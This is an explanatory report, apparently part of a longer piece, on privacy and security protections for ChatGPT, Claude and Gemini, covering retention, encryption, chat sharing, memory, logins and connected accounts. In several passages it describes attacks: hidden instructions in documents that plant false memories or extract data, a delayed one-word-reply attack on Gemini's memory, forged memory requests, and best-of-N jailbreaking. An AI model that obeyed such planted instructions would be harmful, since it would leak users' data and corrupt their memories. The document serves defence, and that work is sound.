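Temporary chats are also a sensible place to open a stranger's document. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude saves memories from them, so an instruction hidden in the document cannot plant one. ChatGPT users should choose "Unpersonalized" before starting. OpenAI explains that a personalised temporary chat can draw on existing memories and plugins, and an attacker could use a hidden instruction to try to steal data from them. Claude's incognito chats leave out its memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Users cannot reopen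 a closed incognito chat, and in the newest version Claude can't create files or run code in one.

Zero data retention is the strictest option in principle. It kept business customers' data out of the order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations, but it did not stop the thieves whom Dragos caught. It also adds little to a 30-day limit. For the person with three years of history, that limit already removes about 97% of what an intruder could find. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the standard for its API, so a customer who already has that limit gains only the deletion of the last month's data.

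Abuse investigators need some record. One of Anthropic's reasons for ending zero data retention on its most capable models is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Each version may look harmless on its own, as may each request in a spying or extortion campaign. Anthropic's limits on staff access and its log of every review help prevent snooping by employees, but they would not stop an intruder who reached the storage itself. To protect against such intruders, Anthropic lets eligible customers add encryption keys that they manage themselves.

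A provider could also keep less than the full text. For consumer chats that its systems flag, Anthropic keeps the safety scores for up to seven years, five years longer than the text. It could delete the text of unflagged chats within days and keep only their scores. But investigators could then no longer reread old chats after discovering a new kind of attack.

Some services, such as end-to-end encrypted messaging apps, store text they cannot read because only the users' devices hold the keys. An assistant can't work entirely this way, since the model has to read the text to answer. But a provider could encrypt old chats under a key on the user's device and decrypt each one only when the user opens it. Someone who stole the database, a court, or the buyer of a bankrupt provider would then get only scrambled text.

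Customer-managed keys on Claude's Enterprise plan give some idea of the features users would lose if only they held the key. Customers who use them cannot search past chats or share chats outside the organisation, even though the protection is weaker, since the provider's software normally still uses the key to decrypt text for the model. With a key held only by the user, ChatGPT also could not build its background profile overnight, and a user who lost the key would lose the history.

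Confidential computing protects text while the model processes it. The processor keeps a program's working memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Before sending a prompt, the user's software can request a signed statement from the chip of which code is running, and withhold the prompt if it is the wrong code.

This design failed in the NEAR AI and Phala break-ins, where intruders could read requests that were meant to be shielded. It helps only if every server has the protection and the user's software checks each one. It also shuts out abuse investigators, so the provider would have to run its misuse checks inside the protected program.

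### Who can open a shared chat

By default, Anthropic now lets owners share chats only with named recipients. The owner enters an email address, and the link opens only for someone who signs in with that address, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*. Of all the sharing designs, this does the most to prevent another search-engine incident, because crawlers have no account to sign in with and the protection doesn't depend on them following instructions. Recipients can still take screenshots of the chat.

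The recipient needs a Claude account under exactly that address, though, and the owner can't send invitations from the mobile app. Someone who wants to show a funny answer to twenty friends will make a public link. If people get used to sharing everything that way, the safer default will achieve little, and only Anthropic can see how often it happens. Google already has the features for a similar design. *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* explains how to share a Gem (a customised version of the assistant) with named people and set a date when their access ends. Users still share chats by public link, and Google warns that anyone with the link can pass it on.

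The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published draft guidance on capability URLs in 2014 that favours both expiry dates and a way to revoke an address. ChatGPT offers only revocation. If people created share links at a steady rate for two years, a quarter of the links would still work at the end with a six-month limit, and about 4% with a 30-day limit. A short limit would have disabled most of the addresses that julian-b got from the Internet Archive. It would not have removed copies of the pages, and it would have done less to protect the Claude chats that were only weeks old when Google listed them.

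Expiry also breaks links that people want to last, such as a link to a chat quoted in a forum answer. Users could choose a permanent link in those cases. The argument for a short default expiry is based on the archives and on arithmetic, because no provider has published a trial of one.

A preview works only if it shows everything that will be shared. OpenAI tells users to review the whole preview before they send a link and lets them share a single answer instead of the conversation, which is probably the simplest way to publish less. Anthropic warns that on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, sharing an older type of artifact also gives viewers access to the files attached to the chat it came from. The share screen could list those files by name, since users may not expect this and shouldn't have to learn it from a help page.

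The preview could also point out passwords, names and medical details, though existing software would do this imperfectly. The language model that Mollaeefar and colleagues used missed nearly a third of the conversations in which experts found private data. A warning would be useful, but the lack of one should not suggest that a conversation contains no private data.

Warnings about search engines have the weakest record of preventing accidental sharing. ChatGPT's share screen had one, but OpenAI still concluded that people were sharing things by accident. CPO Magazine described the warning's font as small and grey, so larger type might have helped.

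A noindex instruction that crawlers can read requires no action from the user and almost no effort from the provider. The evidence for it comes from documented crawler behaviour and the Claude incidents, and outsiders can check that the instruction is present by requesting a live page. It has no effect on archives, scrapers or crawlers that ignore it. The main objection is that some people want strangers to find their chats, which OpenAI was trying to make possible in 2025. A separate publishing feature, with its own screen, would let them do this without exposing everyone who pressed "share".

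Withdrawing a chat is harder than publishing it. The companies' help pages describe several cases in which an action that sounds final leaves something open:

- Deleting a ChatGPT conversation removes its share link, but if the conversation has a scheduled task that the user also shared, the link to the task keeps working.
- Locking a ChatGPT conversation behind a PIN or fingerprint doesn't turn off a link that the user made earlier.
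- On Claude's Pro and Max plans, changing an artifact's access to "Only you" leaves it open to people whom the owner invited by email.
- When a company switches off public links to Gemini chats, the links that its staff have already made continue to work.

A single control would turn off a shared chat, its artifacts, its tasks and every invitation. This is needed because Axios could still find Claude artifacts in Google after the chats were gone. OpenAI and Anthropic already list a user's shared chats in the settings, and OpenAI's list has a button that deletes every link, including links to tasks. The remaining work is mostly to record which items came from which chat.

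Anyone who unpublishes one of Claude's older artifacts cannot publish it again and permanently loses the data saved in it, which gives owners a reason to leave it published.

When a reader continues a shared ChatGPT conversation, ChatGPT makes a private copy that the owner can't withdraw. Claude's invited readers can only view the conversation, so the owner can withdraw more of what was shared, but a colleague can't continue the work from where the owner stopped.

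### What the assistant may remember

A provider could have the assistant ask before it saves each memory. The usual objection is that people stop reading prompts when they see too many. The donated ChatGPT histories suggest that, for the older saved notes, the assistant would typically have asked a few dozen questions at most over someone's whole history. The objection is stronger for newer designs, which save or revise memories continually.

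The user's approval also has to be hard to fake. A typed "yes" in the conversation should not count as consent, because Rehberger's delayed attack on Gemini relied on an ordinary one-word reply. A button outside the conversation, next to the exact words the assistant would save, would be safer. The server should also require that approval, because a forged request like the one LayerX described would never display a question.

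The first time Claude declines to save something about health, religion or another sensitive subject, it offers to start remembering such topics. If the user agrees, a notice appears each time it saves one. It never saves some information, even on request, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Asking only about sensitive subjects seems a good use of the user's limited attention, but it relies on software to recognise them. A planted instruction also may not concern a sensitive subject. For example, a false note about a colleague's email address would be treated as everyday context.

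Recording where each memory came from makes most of the other protections possible. ChatGPT now often shows "Sources" under an answer, such as the past chat, file or email behind it, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer, and it helps only after a memory has influenced something. A user who learns that a document was hostile needs to find every memory that came from it, so the provider has to store the source with each memory. Anthropic doesn't log the changes that individual members make to their Claude memories, which would make it harder for an employer to work out later who changed what.

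Tests most strongly support refusing to save anything prompted by outside content. In the simulated mailbox of Das and colleagues, this rule blocked most thefts, but the assistant also lost whatever it had legitimately learned in the same session. Saving only what the user typed worked as well and lost less legitimate information. Under either rule, an assistant told to "remember the dates in this email" saves nothing unless the provider makes an exception, and the approval button could provide one.

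Users can already do a rougher version of this by hand. The menu beside Claude's message box has a switch that turns memory off for one chat, while keeping the chat in the history. Users have to turn memory off before sending the first message, so they need to know in advance that the chat will involve something untrustworthy.

Giving each project its own memory limits how far a bad note or a private fact can spread. Claude does this by default, and its search of past chats stays inside the project. ChatGPT offers an option called project-only memory. A note planted through a work document would stay in the work project, and a fact about the user's blood pressure saved in a health project would stay out of a message to a financial adviser. None of the experiments on poisoning or misplaced disclosure tested projects, so this is an inference from how recall works. Only people who sort their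 chats into projects benefit, because everything outside a project shares one memory. They also have to repeat the same information in different projects.

Memories could also expire. Gemini keeps the facts that users explicitly ask it to remember until they delete them. A time limit would suit facts that go stale, like a passing illness, but not an allergy, so the assistant could ask the user to confirm old entries instead of deleting them. The limit should run from the day the user last confirmed the memory, not from its last use. ChatGPT loaded every saved memory into every conversation, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, so a last-use rule would have renewed a planted memory each time the user started a chat. No test supports a particular time limit.

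Of the three companies, only Google tells users that deleting a chat is enough to stop the assistant using it. In ChatGPT, a user may have to delete a fact from the memory summary, the saved memories, the chats, the Library and any connected app. "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT bring the fact up less. Claude's older memory also dropped information from deleted chats until Anthropic moved to separate entries, so this design is feasible.

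There is a case for keeping memories after a chat is deleted, because people who delete chats to tidy up may still want the assistant to remember their job. When a user deletes a chat, the provider could list the memories that came from it and ask whether to delete those too. This requires storing the source of each memory. A profile built from hundreds of chats is harder to handle because no entry comes from a single chat, so the provider would have to rebuild the profile from the chats that remain.

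Outsiders can test any of these promises as Jarin and colleagues did, by deleting everything, waiting and asking again.

### Logins, old chats and connected accounts

A passkey is a secret that the user's phone, computer or security key holds and never sends. To log in, the device uses it to sign a message from the website, but only for the real site's address. A phishing page gets nothing it can reuse, and there is no password to guess or to leak from another site. OpenAI lets ordinary users add a passkey but keeps other sign-in methods available, so a thief can try those instead.

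On 30 April 2026, OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security, a setting aimed at journalists, dissidents, elected officials and others at particular risk, according to its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). The setting turns off passwords and login codes sent by email or text, stops training on the account's chats and shortens login sessions. Users need at least two passkeys or security keys. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* warns that users who lose both their keys and their recovery codes may lose the account, because support staff cannot let them back in. Even users with a valid recovery key must wait 48 hours to get back in, which gives the owner time to notice a thief.

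That is too strict to impose on a billion people, many of whom lose phones. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required it of individuals who use its most permissive models for cybersecurity work, but not of the general public. The case for passkeys is based on past theft and reuse of passwords, but infostealers also take session tokens. Shorter sessions help because more of the tokens expire before a thief can use them, but users have to log in more often.

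Claude accounts have no passwords. Users log in with a Google account or a link that Anthropic emails them, according to Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*. Password leaks at other services don't affect Claude accounts directly, but an attacker who controls a user's mailbox can log in.

Requiring users to log in again before exporting data or searching old chats would limit what a thief could do with a stolen session. A ChatGPT user who requests a data export receives a link by email or text message. The link lasts 24 hours and works only in the account that requested it, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, and Anthropic has the same rule for Claude. A thief with only a session token can't see the message, which also alerts the owner. A thief who bought a full infostealer log may also have access to the owner's mailbox.

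Even without an export, a thief with a stolen session can scroll through the old chats or ask the assistant what it knows. A provider could let a session open the last 30 days freely and require a passkey for anything older, including memory. The thief would then find no more than under short retention, while the owner kept the whole history. This proposal is untested, and it would not protect chats from database breaches, court orders or bankruptcies. Without a fresh login, the assistant could also draw on fewer old chats, so its answers would sometimes be worse.

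ChatGPT's locked chats are a first step toward protecting conversations from someone holding the user's unlocked phone. Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was working on them, and OpenAI's help pages now describe them. ChatGPT does not use new messages in a locked chat to personalise ordinary chats. But it keeps whatever it remembered from the chat before the user locked it, so someone with the unlocked phone might still learn it by asking. A user made this argument in *App Lock / PIN Lock for ChatGPT web and desktop*, a request on OpenAI's forum for a lock that covers the whole app.

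A service that tightens its login must still let people who have lost access to their accounts get a copy of their data, since the law in Europe and elsewhere entitles them to one. OpenAI's Privacy Portal accepts requests from people who cannot sign in and may ask them to verify that they own the account. If control of the account's mailbox is enough to pass that check, an attacker could find it easier to get the data through the portal than through the login page.

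Limits on connectors matter because a linked mailbox can hold more than the chats do. Before Gemini takes certain actions, users can answer "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" or "Always allow". People who tire of the question will pick "Always allow", and then the control no longer protects them. A limit the user sets once, such as access to only the past year of email, would be more reliable. The person with ten years of messages and three years of chats had 832 sensitive items within an intruder's reach. Limiting access to one year of email and 30 days of chats would leave about 61. But the assistant could then no longer find an old contract in the mailbox, which may be why the person connected it.

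OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that keeps users' data stored but limits how it can get out of ChatGPT. ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages and cannot show images in ordinary answers. Deep research and agent mode are off. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services, and actions that change them, where these conflict with its protections. It resembles the defence that stopped every theft in the experiment by Das and colleagues but made the assistant much less useful. OpenAI does not promise that the mode will stop every theft, and expects some risk to remain from apps the user leaves on or undiscovered techniques.

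Lockdown Mode does not change memory, and a hidden instruction in a file can still affect what ChatGPT does. An attacker may therefore still be able to plant a note in memory during a chat where the mode is on. Users can turn the mode off for one conversation when they need the live web, and if ChatGPT recalled the note there, it could send data out. Turning memory off as well would prevent this, but the assistant would then neither remember the user nor browse freely.
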